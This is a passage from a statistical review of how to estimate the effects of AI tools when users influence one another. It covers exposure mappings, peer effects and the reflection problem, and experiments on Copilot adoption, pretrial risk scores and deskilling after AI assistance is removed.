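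An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value, even in a large trial. Sävje defines a person's *specification error* as the gap between their actual outcome and the average outcome for their exposure. The estimate is consistent (it approaches the true value as the sample grows) if both the errors and the exposures are only weakly related across people. Large errors do little harm in a big sample if they are unrelated, but they can make the estimate inaccurate when everyone's exposure is wrong in the same way. His examples are a vaccine trial that might tip a population into herd immunity, and a market that can settle into either of two equilibria.

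An office can behave like that market. Suppose a firm tosses a coin to decide whether each of its 1,000 employees gets an assistant, and managers adopt a new report format if more than half do. The assistant saves 10 minutes per report under the old format and 40 under the new one, because the new format is slow to produce by hand. The expected exposure effect is about 25 minutes, but any single trial will give an estimate of either 10 or 40, and adding employees won't bring it closer to 25. Sävje suggests either choosing a design under which only one of the outcomes is likely or splitting the population into isolated parts that can settle differently. Researchers generally can't test his condition, but it is much easier to believe than the claim that the mapping is exactly right.

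Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, do not accept the redefined effect as the thing to estimate. They want to know how far interference extends, so they treat the difference between the redefined effect and the true one as bias. They derive this bias separately for leaving out people who matter and for summarising the right people badly. The disagreement is mostly about what the estimate is for. The redefined effect is adequate for an auditor describing what one allocation of licences did, as long as the audit states the allocation. A firm planning a different allocation has more reason to worry about the bias.

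Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, describe more exactly what a researcher recovers with a wrong mapping. Among all models in which outcomes depend only on the chosen summary, the researcher recovers the one closest to the true outcomes in mean squared error. The usual direct and spillover estimates are the two parts of that model's marginal policy effect, which can differ from the true one.

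They get a sharper result when effects travel both locally, through a network, and globally, through something like a market price. Under their assumptions, a researcher who models only one of these channels still recovers that channel's spillover in large samples. For an AI writing tool, a study of tips passed between friends could therefore estimate the effect of the tips correctly but miss the jobs that users take from other applicants, which would make its estimate of the total effect too favourable.

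Researchers can also estimate effects without an exposure mapping. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (He and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) compares average outcomes if every cluster followed one policy with those if every cluster followed another. Its motivating case is a South African trial that offered some communities a small payment for using an HIV home test. People were more likely to test when relatives had the offer too, and families often spanned several communities, so the communities without the offer were not an unaffected comparison group. The method requires a network that includes everyone who might affect a person's outcome, and it remains valid if the network also includes people who don't. It is well suited to estimating a policy's overall effect, but less informative about how effects spread between people.

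### Testing a mapping and learning one from data

*On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves a severe limit on checking an exposure mapping against data. A test can err by rejecting a correct mapping or by accepting a wrong one. For any test of any exposure mapping, the worst-case probabilities of these two errors add up to at least one, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. This holds at every sample size, even when the true outcomes are as far from the mapping as possible. One experiment reveals only one column of the table of potential outcomes, whereas a mapping restricts all of them.

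Tests can still work if the researcher rules out some possibilities in advance. Gao and colleagues construct a test that reliably distinguishes no interference from a model in which outcomes change linearly with the average treatment of a person's contacts. Tiwari and Basu allow a broader class of outcomes, but they demonstrate their test's power by simulation, not by proof. They remove the part of each outcome that the mapping explains and check whether the remainder is still related to treatments across the network, which it shouldn't be if the mapping is correct. They can test several mappings at once, such as one with direct contacts only and another that adds contacts of contacts, while limiting the chance of wrongly rejecting any correct one. A rejection is therefore useful evidence against a mapping, but passing the test doesn't show that the mapping is correct.

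Another approach is to learn the mapping from data. *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) uses a neural network to learn a detailed exposure for each person, then tests whether it is still related to outcomes after accounting for a simpler, hand-made exposure. If it is, the simpler mapping omits information related to outcomes. This approach also depends on assumptions about the causal structure.

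A learned mapping can also predict well and still misestimate spillovers, as *Causal Inference under Interference with Learned Exposure Mappings* (Cao, 2026) shows with air pollution. Whether cleaning up one place improves health in another depends on how the pollution moves, which researchers have to infer. In a simulation, Cao fitted four models of that movement. All four predicted pollution levels almost equally well, explaining 97.0% to 97.5% of the variation, but their estimates of the spillover on health ranged from 1.78 to 2.27, against a true value of 2.0. Two models that both explained 97.5% gave estimates of 2.00 and 2.27, so predictive accuracy could not have identified the better one.

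The estimates differed more for an intervention at a single site, ranging from 0.51 to 1.56. Yet all four models' estimates of the intervention's overall effect were between 0.303 and 0.305. In this simulation, at least, a poor mapping distorted the estimates of who affects whom far more than the estimate of the total effect. An auditor who trained a model on message logs to infer how an AI assistant's influence spreads could face the same problem, and good predictions of employees' output would be only weak evidence that the model had inferred the spread correctly.

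### What an AI trial can record

Some exposures to an AI system are easy to observe. Account lists show who has access, usage logs show who opened the assistant and how often, and staff lists give a first idea of who works with whom. These records are enough to compute all three mappings in the opening table. But "no access" in these records means only no access through the firm, and some employees will have private accounts.

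Conversations are harder to trace because an employee who explains a good prompt over lunch leaves no log. Surveys can recover some of these links. In the school experiment, researchers asked students to name up to ten others they had recently chosen to spend time with. A cautious researcher could also count everyone on the same floor as a possible contact. Karwa and colleagues confirm that including too many people leaves the assumption valid, whereas leaving out people who matter changes the effect being estimated. But including more people makes fixed contrasts harder to estimate, because full exposure becomes rarer. If coin tosses assign treatment, going from ten possible contacts to twenty lowers the chance of full exposure from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 2.1 million.

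Copied text can travel further than the mappings account for. An employee with the assistant might send a template to a colleague, who passes it to someone in another department. If that third person has no colleague with access, all three mappings class them as unexposed, and any improvement in their work makes the spillover look smaller than it is. A document system may record a file that people forward whole, but not a paragraph that someone retypes.

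Changed norms are the hardest to capture, because they can reach everyone in an organisation at once. If managers start to expect a first draft within the hour, the change affects employees with and without the assistant, and no comparison within the firm can isolate the effect. The researcher has to randomise among several organisations, as the school experiment did. For students who neither took part nor had a friend who did, that experiment estimated that being in a host school raised wristband wearing by 6 points. The interval ran from −7 to 18, so even with 56 schools, the data could not distinguish a sizeable change in the general climate from none.

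## When people influence one another

An employee who has an AI assistant can change the work of a colleague who doesn't in two ways. The employee may pass on something the assistant produced, such as a template. The employee may also start finishing reports by noon, and the colleague may speed up to keep pace. Keeping pace is a peer effect, because the colleague would respond in the same way if the employee had become faster by taking a typing course.

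Exposure mappings don't distinguish effects that spread through other people's treatment from effects that spread through their outcomes, which is why Aronow and Samii call theirs "reduced form". A firm can't use such a mapping to learn whether banning shared templates would stop the effect, or whether the benefits of a typing course would spread too. Peer-effect models address these questions by letting each person's outcome depend on other people's outcomes, but that dependence is hard to estimate.

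### The reflection problem

Teammates often work at a similar pace. The economist Charles Manski separated three explanations for such similarity, applied here to the number of reports people write:

- *Behaviour:* people write more because their teammates write more.
- *Background:* people write more because their teammates are experienced, however much those teammates write.
- *Surroundings:* the whole team has a good manager or easy clients, and nobody influences anybody.

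Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed how hard it is to tell these apart from data on outcomes. A simple linear model of person i in a large team is

yᵢ = α + βȳ + γxᵢ + δx̄ + uᵢ

Here y is reports per week, x is years of experience, and ȳ and x̄ are the team averages. β measures the influence of teammates' behaviour, δ the influence of their background, and u covers everything else, including surroundings. If u averages out to zero within each team, averaging the equation over the team and solving for ȳ gives

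ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)x̄] / (1 − β)

Putting this back into the first equation leaves

yᵢ = α/(1 − β) + γxᵢ + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)] x̄

We can estimate γ and the coefficient on x̄ from the data, but that coefficient depends on both β and δ. Suppose both estimates are 1. Then β = 0.5 with δ = 0 fits perfectly, and so does β = 0 with δ = 1. If experienced teams also get easier clients, β and δ could both be zero. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, yet speeding up one teammate would also speed up the others only in the case where β = 0.5.

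This is called the *reflection problem*, by analogy with a mirror. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which one causes the movement.

An earlier draft, Manski (1991), proves that outcomes alone don't reveal who belongs to whose group either. If a researcher regresses each person's outcome on their group's average, the slope is exactly 1 for any grouping, even one by first letter of surname, so that slope is not evidence of influence.

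### Friends who were already alike

Friendship data pose a related problem, because people tend to befriend people like themselves, which sociologists call *homophily*. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey inspires him, which is contagion. He might also jump because the two met through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Stopping Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if there is contagion.

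Knowing who acted first doesn't show whether one person influenced the other. If Joey started using an AI tool last month, that suggests Joey likes new gadgets. Ian is Joey's friend, so Ian probably likes them too, and is more likely to start this month even if he never notices what Joey does. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unmeasured trait affects both friendships and behaviour, data on the two can't separate contagion from homophily without strong assumptions. One careful study they discuss matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics, but one it didn't include could still have mattered.

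Shalizi and Thomas also reject a popular test based on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a lopsided correlation looks like evidence of contagion. But they found lopsided correlations in a simulated network with no influence. Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait, because when people copy their friends, a trait that friends share can predict behaviour without affecting it.

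These problems apply to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of Microsoft engineers by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026). Engineers had 216% higher odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, if more than a quarter of their "skip-level peers" (colleagues under the same boss's boss) had used it, according to LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026). Henley reports 54% higher odds when at least a quarter of an engineer's code reviewers had recently used the tool. For an engineer who would otherwise have a 10% chance of trying it, these figures correspond to chances of about 26% and 15%.

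Colleagues under one senior manager often do similar work and hear the same announcements, which could also explain the pattern that LeadDev's headline attributes to peer pressure. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties) and such shared exposures as nearly ubiquitous sources of error. Henley adds that managers' use was even more strongly linked to adoption. That link could reflect either personal influence or a manager's control over everyone's surroundings.

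### What networks and random assignment add

Detailed network data can sometimes solve the reflection problem. Suppose Maya works with Omar, and Omar works with Petra, but Maya and Petra never meet. Petra's experience can raise Omar's output, which can in turn raise Maya's. If Petra's experience affects Maya's output only through Omar's, it acts as an *instrument*, a source of variation in Omar's output that is otherwise unrelated to Maya's. This approach doesn't work in a team where everyone works with everyone, because Petra could then affect Maya directly.

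This method works only if Maya and Petra aren't alike for other reasons, so homophily can undermine it. It can also fail for a purely statistical reason, as Hayes and Levin (2024) show in *Peer effects in the linear-in-means model may be inestimable even when identified*. As people have more contacts, the averages over each person's contacts become nearly the same, and the estimates can become unreliable even in a very large sample. For example, if experience is unrelated to who works with whom, the average over 100 contacts varies only a tenth as much as individual experience does. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) likewise concludes that friends of friends are "not a panacea".

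Wang and Jadbabaie (2025), in *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation*, suggest models that add up contacts' characteristics instead of averaging them, which avoids the problem if some people have more contacts than others. But a sum implies that ten fast colleagues have twice the influence of five, which may be wrong for an office where people compare themselves with the typical colleague.

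Random assignment deals with homophily more directly. If a coin toss decides who gets an AI assistant, shared tastes can't affect which contacts have access. Weighting by exposure probabilities, as in the school experiment on conflict, then gives the effect of colleagues' access. Separating the effects of forwarded templates and changed behaviour requires another assumption or experiment.

### The social multiplier

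Peer effects also change how much a system does in total. Suppose an assistant raises its user's output by 2 reports a week, and everyone's output also moves by half of any change in the group average. If everyone gets the assistant, output first rises by 2. People respond to that rise by adding 1, then respond to the extra 1 by adding 0.5, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4

The factor 1/(1 − β), which is 2 here, is the *social multiplier*. The linear contagion model that Bhadra and Schweinberger describe extends this sum to networks. Each term covers influence one step further away than the last, from colleagues to colleagues' colleagues and beyond.

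A trial within one large group would miss half of the total effect. If a random half of the group gets access, the average rises by 2, and everyone gains half of that through the influence of others. People with access gain 3 and people without it gain 1, so the trial would measure an effect of 2.

| Share with access | Gain with access | Gain without access | Gap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
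| 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, the gain with access is for the first and only user, and in the last row, the gain without access is for the one person left out. The gap between the two gains is the same in every row because the group average raises both equally. The direct and indirect effects are each 2, so the marginal and global effects are both 4.

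The total depends heavily on β. Full deployment would raise output by 2.5 if β were 0.2 and by 10 if it were 0.8. The responses also take time, so a trial that ended after people had reacted once would measure an increase of 3, even if it covered everyone.

Randomising whole offices would recover the full effect of 4 reports per person, as long as offices don't influence one another. But results of 2 within offices and 4 between them wouldn't prove that β is 0.5, because the trials would give the same results if nobody reacted to colleagues' output and shared templates added 2 reports per person in a fully equipped office. To tell these explanations apart, a firm could randomise something that changes behaviour but can't be passed on, such as the typing course. If the course directly added 1 report per person but raised the average by 2 when a whole office took it, people would be responding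 to their colleagues' behaviour. An auditor who only needs the effect of full deployment can stop at the trial of whole offices.

### Experiments at work and in school

The largest workplace trial found little sign that AI use or its effects spread between colleagues, but it was poorly suited to detecting such spread. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomised access to Microsoft 365 Copilot among 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. Going from no licensed coworkers to the median share of 11.9% was associated with a rise of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks in which a worker used Copilot at all. The effects on work also differed little between workers with more and fewer licensed coworkers.

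The median worker had just one close coworker with access. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, enough for a small fraction of its Microsoft Office users. The main estimates also compare workers within the same firm, which cancels out any change that reached everyone there. Workers' firms predicted their use far better than their coworkers' access did, so training or management may have mattered, though Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe either.

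*AI Adoption Spillovers* (Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos, 2026) describes a small experiment at four Mexican high schools, designed to measure behaviour directly. The researchers planned to seat students at random for computer-based tests and record every screen. Students mostly see the classmates in front of them, so random seating varies how much AI use each student could observe. The number of classmates ahead then serves as an instrument for the number ahead who use AI. If each extra classmate ahead raised a student's chance of using AI by 1 percentage point, and 40% of those classmates used it, the effect per AI-using classmate would be 1/0.4 = 2.5 percentage points.

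This calculation requires that classmates seated ahead affect a student only through their AI use. Balmori and colleagues argue that seats differ in no other relevant way because the proctor keeps moving, but a student at the back might still feel less watched. If 30% of students would use AI anyway, the trial can detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between students with few and many classmates ahead, using at most 304 observations where AI is allowed. The June 2026 registration contains no results.

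Stronger evidence that people respond to how many others use AI comes from an experiment in which the researchers set that number. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents' answers could decide whether they received the subscription. The amount they would pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI, and was more than 60% higher in the 80% scenario than in the 20% scenario.

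Some parents also read that students with AI access had scored nearly 20% lower when later tested without it. This made them more pessimistic about AI and raised the share who preferred a world where no students use it from 44% to 57%, but it hardly changed what they would pay. In follow-up experiments, use by others had little effect on how good parents thought the AI was, so Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the demand to social pressure rather than learning. The parents in these experiments were responding to a statewide percentage, however, and might respond differently to AI use among their children's classmates.

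There is less evidence on whether the effects of AI use spread to classmates. PPC Land reports on a study of Chinese pupils in which AI adopters' scores on county-wide exams fell by about 23%. The share of adopters in a class had no significant effect on the scores of pupils who never adopted AI. Pupils chose whether to use AI, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

### Populations that mix people and AI agents

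Some of the accounts that influence people on an online platform may be AI agents. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, consider experiments in which the researcher can't see which accounts are human or who influences whom. They aim to estimate the global treatment effect averaged over humans only, which compares treating every account with treating none. The AI agents stay on the platform and react in both cases.

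The method starts with a prior probability that each account is human, perhaps from a bot detector. If these probabilities are accurate and average 0.8 across a large set of accounts, about 80% of those accounts are human, though we can't tell from the probabilities whether any single account is.

The hidden links call for a different idea, *causal message passing*. It assumes that each account receives many small influences from others, which depend on their current treatments and their outcomes in the previous round. In a large population the individual links average out, so the researcher only has to track averages. For a large set of accounts S in round t, the model is

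average outcome of S = δ + τπₜ(S) + aπₜ + bνₜ₋₁ + cπₜνₜ₋₁

Here πₜ(S) is the treated share of the set, πₜ is the treated share of all accounts, and νₜ₋₁ is the average outcome of all accounts one round earlier. The baseline δ and the effect of an account's own treatment, τ, are each an average of a human value and an AI value, weighted by the set's share of humans. The last three terms are the spillovers.

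The researcher forms sets of accounts with different human shares and treatment histories, fits the equation to all of them, and then sets the human share to 1. The researcher runs the equation forward twice, once with everyone treated and once with no one treated, and compares the two averages. For this to work, both the sets with more humans and the sets with fewer must include some with higher and some with lower treated shares, and the treated share of the whole population must change over time. If these conditions hold and the model is right, the estimate approaches the true human effect as the population grows, even though the researcher never learns which accounts are human.

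Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating platform with 200 users, all played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was told to be optimistic when playing the 100 "humans" and cynical when playing the 100 bots. The treatment replaced one of the four discussion threads in a user's feed with a success story, and the researchers measured how many of the four threads the user liked or replied to. The share of users treated rose from 20% to 50% to 80% over 12 rounds. To find the true effects, the researchers ran parallel simulations with everyone treated and with no one treated.

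| Quantity | Change in threads engaged with |
|---|---|
| True effect on humans | +0.505 |
| True effect on bots | −0.418 |
| True effect on all users | +0.043 |
| New method, bot detector with about 8% errors | +0.605 |
| New method, about 2% errors | +0.475 |
| New method, about 1% errors | +0.389 |
| Treated minus untreated, all users | −0.022 |
| Treated minus untreated, likely humans only | −0.028 |

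The new method came much closer to the human effect than the simple comparisons did. An average over all users would hide that effect, because humans and bots reacted in opposite directions. The presence of bots can't explain the failure in the last row, where roughly nine in ten users or more were human. Treated and untreated humans there behaved almost identically, so nearly all of the effect must have reached both, through livelier threads or through moods carried over from earlier rounds. Comparing them removed this shared effect, as in the office example.

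The same figures cast some doubt on the method. Its equation gives humans and bots identical spillovers, so the total effects on them can differ only through τ. Yet in the simulation a user's own treatment made almost no difference for either type, while the total effects differed by more than 0.9. The method may have been accurate because the treated shares of all the sets rose together, so τ could have included the two types' different reactions to other users. If so, the method could be much less accurate in an experiment where the sets' treated shares varied independently.

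## How users change with repeated exposure to an AI aid

A person's past use of an AI system can change how they respond to it, even if nobody around them uses it. In the Dane County trial described earlier, this could create interference, because the risk scores the judge has already seen may affect their decision about the next defendant.

### A pretrial experiment with one judge

The Dane County trial studied hearings held soon after an arrest, where a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or require a cash deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation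 only for even-numbered cases.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 of these cases and found little overall effect. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the scores and in 705 of the 948 cases with them. But the scores did have some influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and about 25% when they had. Disagreement fell both where the recommendation was stricter than the judge and where it was more lenient, so the average decision hardly changed.

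Both analyses assume no interference between cases, and Imai and colleagues tested this assumption. The judge heard the cases on 274 dates, about seven per date. For every second date, they checked whether decisions were harsher or milder when the judge had seen more scores on the date before. They then redrew the earlier dates' assignments many times to see how strong a relation chance alone would produce. In 71% of the redraws, the relation was at least as strong as the real one, so the test found no sign of spillover.

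Imai and colleagues warn that their test could probably detect only large effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a spillover only if the odds of a harsher decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 when the previous date went from no scored cases to all scored cases. For a judge who otherwise required cash in 25% of cases, that would mean a rise to about 48%.

Raji and Liu object that the judge may respond to the overall share of cases that come with scores, which barely changes from one date to the next. After 700 cases, switching one date's seven cases from unscored to scored raises the share by only 1 percentage point. The test reshuffles which cases had scores but leaves the overall share at about half, so a judge who had formed a habit suited to that share would look the same in every redraw. A bigger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because a longer trial would make the share even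 steadier.

This doesn't show that the Dane County judge responded to the average. The trial provides no evidence either way, because its one judge saw scores in half of all cases throughout, and there is no other rate of exposure to compare with.

### Three ways a judge could adapt

Raji and Liu model a judge who has a default decision for each case. If the recommendation differs from it, the judge follows the recommendation with some probability, called *compliance* here. They propose three ways in which compliance could depend on past cases:

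- *Exposure:* compliance rises with the share of past cases that came with a score. People like to decide consistently, so they may ignore a source of information that is often missing.
- *Limited capacity:* compliance falls as the judge sees more high-risk scores, because they can act on only so many warnings.
- *Low trust:* compliance falls as the judge sees more scores that prove wrong.

The exposure model in its simplest form is

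compliance = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

where b is the baseline and a is the sensitivity to exposure. The effect of the scores on the detention rate is compliance multiplied by ρ, the average disagreement. More exactly, ρ is the detention rate that the recommendations would produce minus the judge's own rate. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel in ρ. In the unscored Dane County cases, the judge and the recommendation disagreed about 30% of the time, but the recommendation called for cash only 11 percentage points more often than the judge did.

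Suppose b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3. If a trial randomises individual cases, each judge sees scores in about half of them. Compliance is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the measured effect is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If the trial instead randomises judges, some see a score in every case and others see none. Compliance among those who see scores is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the measured effect is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That is also the effect of full deployment, so randomising by case underestimates it by 6 percentage points.

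Under the other two models, the error is in the opposite direction. A judge who sees scores in every case gets twice as many warnings and sees twice as many mistakes as one who sees scores in half of them. For these two models, the table keeps a and ρ the same but sets b to 0.5. It assumes that half of all scores are high-risk and that a quarter prove wrong.

| Model | Compliance with scores in half of cases | Compliance with scores in all cases | Effect found by randomising cases | Effect of full deployment |
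|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.210 |
| Limited capacity | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Low trust | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.120 |

The low-trust model fits pretrial hearings badly. It requires the judge to learn how each case turned out before deciding the next, but a judge who detains someone never finds out what that person would have done if released. Raji and Liu suggest it may be better suited to medical diagnosis, where the patient's condition often becomes clear whatever the doctor decides.

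A trial with a single rate of exposure can't show which model applies, so it can't show whether its estimate is too low or too high. Raji and Liu therefore call for trials that vary exposure between decision-makers. They need only two judges in their worked example because they assume the judges are identical. Real judges differ in severity, so a real trial would need many more.

Raji and Liu also ran semi-synthetic simulations, in which they divided real Dane County case records among two or three simulated judges who adapted according to the models. In the exposure simulation, giving all the scored cases to one judge instead of splitting them equally changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Only 154 of the 1,891 defendants were non-white women, so estimates for them are sensitive to small changes. The effect on whether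 decisions were correct typically changed about a tenth as much as the effect on the decisions.

The simulations treat the real judge's recorded decisions as the defaults, even where the judge had already seen the scores. Raji and Liu also report opposite effects of lowering the capacity model's threshold for recommending detention: the measured effect shrinks in one of the main text and appendix, and grows in the other.

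### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose estimands for how people adapt to an aid. They compare four situations a person could be in at decision t, depending on whether the person has the aid now and whether they had it for all their earlier decisions or none.

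Let Yᵢₜ(h, z) be the outcome of person i's decision t. Here h is 1 if the person had the aid for every earlier decision and 0 if they never had it, and z is 1 if they have it now and 0 if not. The four effects are averages over N people:

Global effect: τₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, 1) − Yᵢₜ(0, 0)]

Immediate effect: δₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(0, 1) − Yᵢₜ(0, 0)]

Habituation effect: Δₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, 1) − Yᵢₜ(0, 1)]

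Skilling effect: λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, 0) − Yᵢₜ(0, 0)]

The global effect compares constant assistance with none. The immediate effect is the effect of receiving the aid for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference that past assistance makes to people who have the aid now. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. A negative skilling effect indicates deskilling, and a positive one means people learned something they can use without the aid.

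Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels Yᵢₜ(0, 1), which leaves

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Suppose doctors reading scans have these rates of correct diagnosis:

| Earlier decisions | With the aid now | Without the aid now |
|---|---|---|
| All with the aid | 76% | 64% |
| None with the aid | 80% | 70% |

The immediate effect is +10 points and the habituation effect is −4, so the global effect is +6. The skilling effect is −6. If a hospital switched the aid on and off among its experienced users, it would find a gap of 12 points, from 64% without the aid to 76% with it. This gap is twice the global effect because the doctors have become 6 points worse at working alone.

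The same terms apply to the judge in the exposure model, with the detention rate as the outcome. The first score a judge sees has an effect of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and habituation adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a global effect of 0.21. The skilling effect is zero because the judge returns to the default decision whenever there is no score. The estimate of 0.15 from randomising cases matches none of these four effects.

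Immediate and habituation effects are particularly informative when they have opposite signs. If the aid does harm at first but people do better with experience, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use it on actual decisions, or an interface that is easier to learn. If the aid helps at first but the benefit fades, people may be relying on it too much or may have begun to ignore it. In either case, it could help to give refresher training or to offer the aid only for decisions where it is most useful. Both causes produce the same signs, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing users.

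A global effect near zero can hide either pattern. If an immediate gain of 10 points were followed by a habituation loss of 9, the aid would appear to do almost nothing, even though it works well for new users.

The split also helps to explain why an aid's effect changes during a trial. Nobody has a history with the aid at the first decision, so the habituation effect there is zero, and

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

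The part in brackets captures changes that would affect even a first-time user, such as harder cases or staff who have gained experience on the job. The rest comes from repeated use of the aid.

### The stepped double-wedge design

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial had some people who used the aid more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lingered after its removal. An AI tool did the searching and screening, and Wang checked the extracted data by hand. She changed the tool's answer on this point for 36 trials, so the count depends a good deal on one person's judgment.

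To estimate all four effects, a trial needs people in all four situations at the same time. In a standard *stepped-wedge* trial, people start a treatment at different, randomly chosen times. Wang and Baiocchi's *stepped double-wedge* design adds people who start with the aid and lose it at different times, along with some who always have it and some who never do. With three decisions per person, there are six schedules:

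| Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Situation at decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Aid | Aid | Always aided |
| Aid | Aid | None | Aid just removed |
| Aid | None | None | Not used |
| None | Aid | Aid | Not used |
| None | None | Aid | Aided for the first time |
| None | None | None | Never aided |

Each effect at decision 3 is the difference between two groups' average outcomes. For example, the skilling effect is the average for those who have just lost the aid minus the average for those who never had it. At decision 2, all six schedules are useful, because someone who will lose the aid at decision 3 has had it at every decision so far.

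These differences are unbiased under several assumptions. One person's aid must not affect another person's decisions, and the aid must affect the outcome only through the decision. People must not adjust to future changes in their schedule, for instance by practising alone because they know they will lose the aid next week. The algorithm must also stay the same throughout the trial. Participants who depend on the aid may leave when they lose it, which would bias the comparison.

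The assumption that other people's aid does not affect a user's outcomes often fails in practice. Doctors may tell colleagues that an aid is unreliable, or compete for intensive-care beds after following its advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving whole hospitals or other clusters the same schedule in such cases, which requires a larger trial. Their formal framework covers only aids that recommend a single decision. It excludes large language models because their answers depend on what the user asks and may adapt to the user over time.

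The double-wedge design needs a large sample even when its assumptions hold. A trial that only compares people who always have the aid with people who never do can use everyone to estimate the global effect, whereas the double-wedge design puts many participants on other schedules. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimises the worst-case total error across the four effects. For three decisions, it puts about 41% of people on the "always" and "never" schedules. If outcomes are equally variable in every group, estimating the global effect at the third decision as precisely as the simpler trial would then take about two and a half times as many people. The share of people on these two schedules falls further as the number of decisions grows.

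Randomising each decision separately needs fewer people but gives a biased estimate of the global effect when users adapt. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three patterns, with the share of correct decisions as the outcome. In a long trial of an aid that is right 90% of the time and appears for half of all decisions, their formulas give the following:

- *Automation bias:* if constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the aid, the trial understates its benefit by 8 points.
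- *Calibrated reliance:* if constant use makes people 20 points more likely to agree when the aid is right and 20 points less likely when it is wrong, the trial understates the benefit by 10 points.
- *Alert fatigue:* if agreement would fall by 20 points for someone who had seen nothing but wrong recommendations, the trial overstates the benefit by only 0.8 points, because the aid is rarely wrong.

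Removing the bias is worth the loss of precision only if the trial is large enough. In simulations of automation bias where agreement shifted by 20 points, the double-wedge design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect with less total error than randomising decisions. It needed more than about 833 for a shift of 10 points and 3,678 for a shift of 5. For alert fatigue, it needed more than about 5,827 even at the strongest setting. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers, so most trials of that kind would be too small for the double wedge to improve the estimate of the global effect. The design could still be worth using, since randomising decisions gives no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

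### Performance after the aid is removed

Some experiments already estimate a skilling effect without calling it that. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. One group worked through a set of problems with a sidebar containing the language model GPT-5, which already had the answers. The other group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

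| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skilling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −17 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −6 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −13 |

The estimate of −17 points is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. This excluded similar shares of both groups, so −6 points is the more reliable estimate for fractions.

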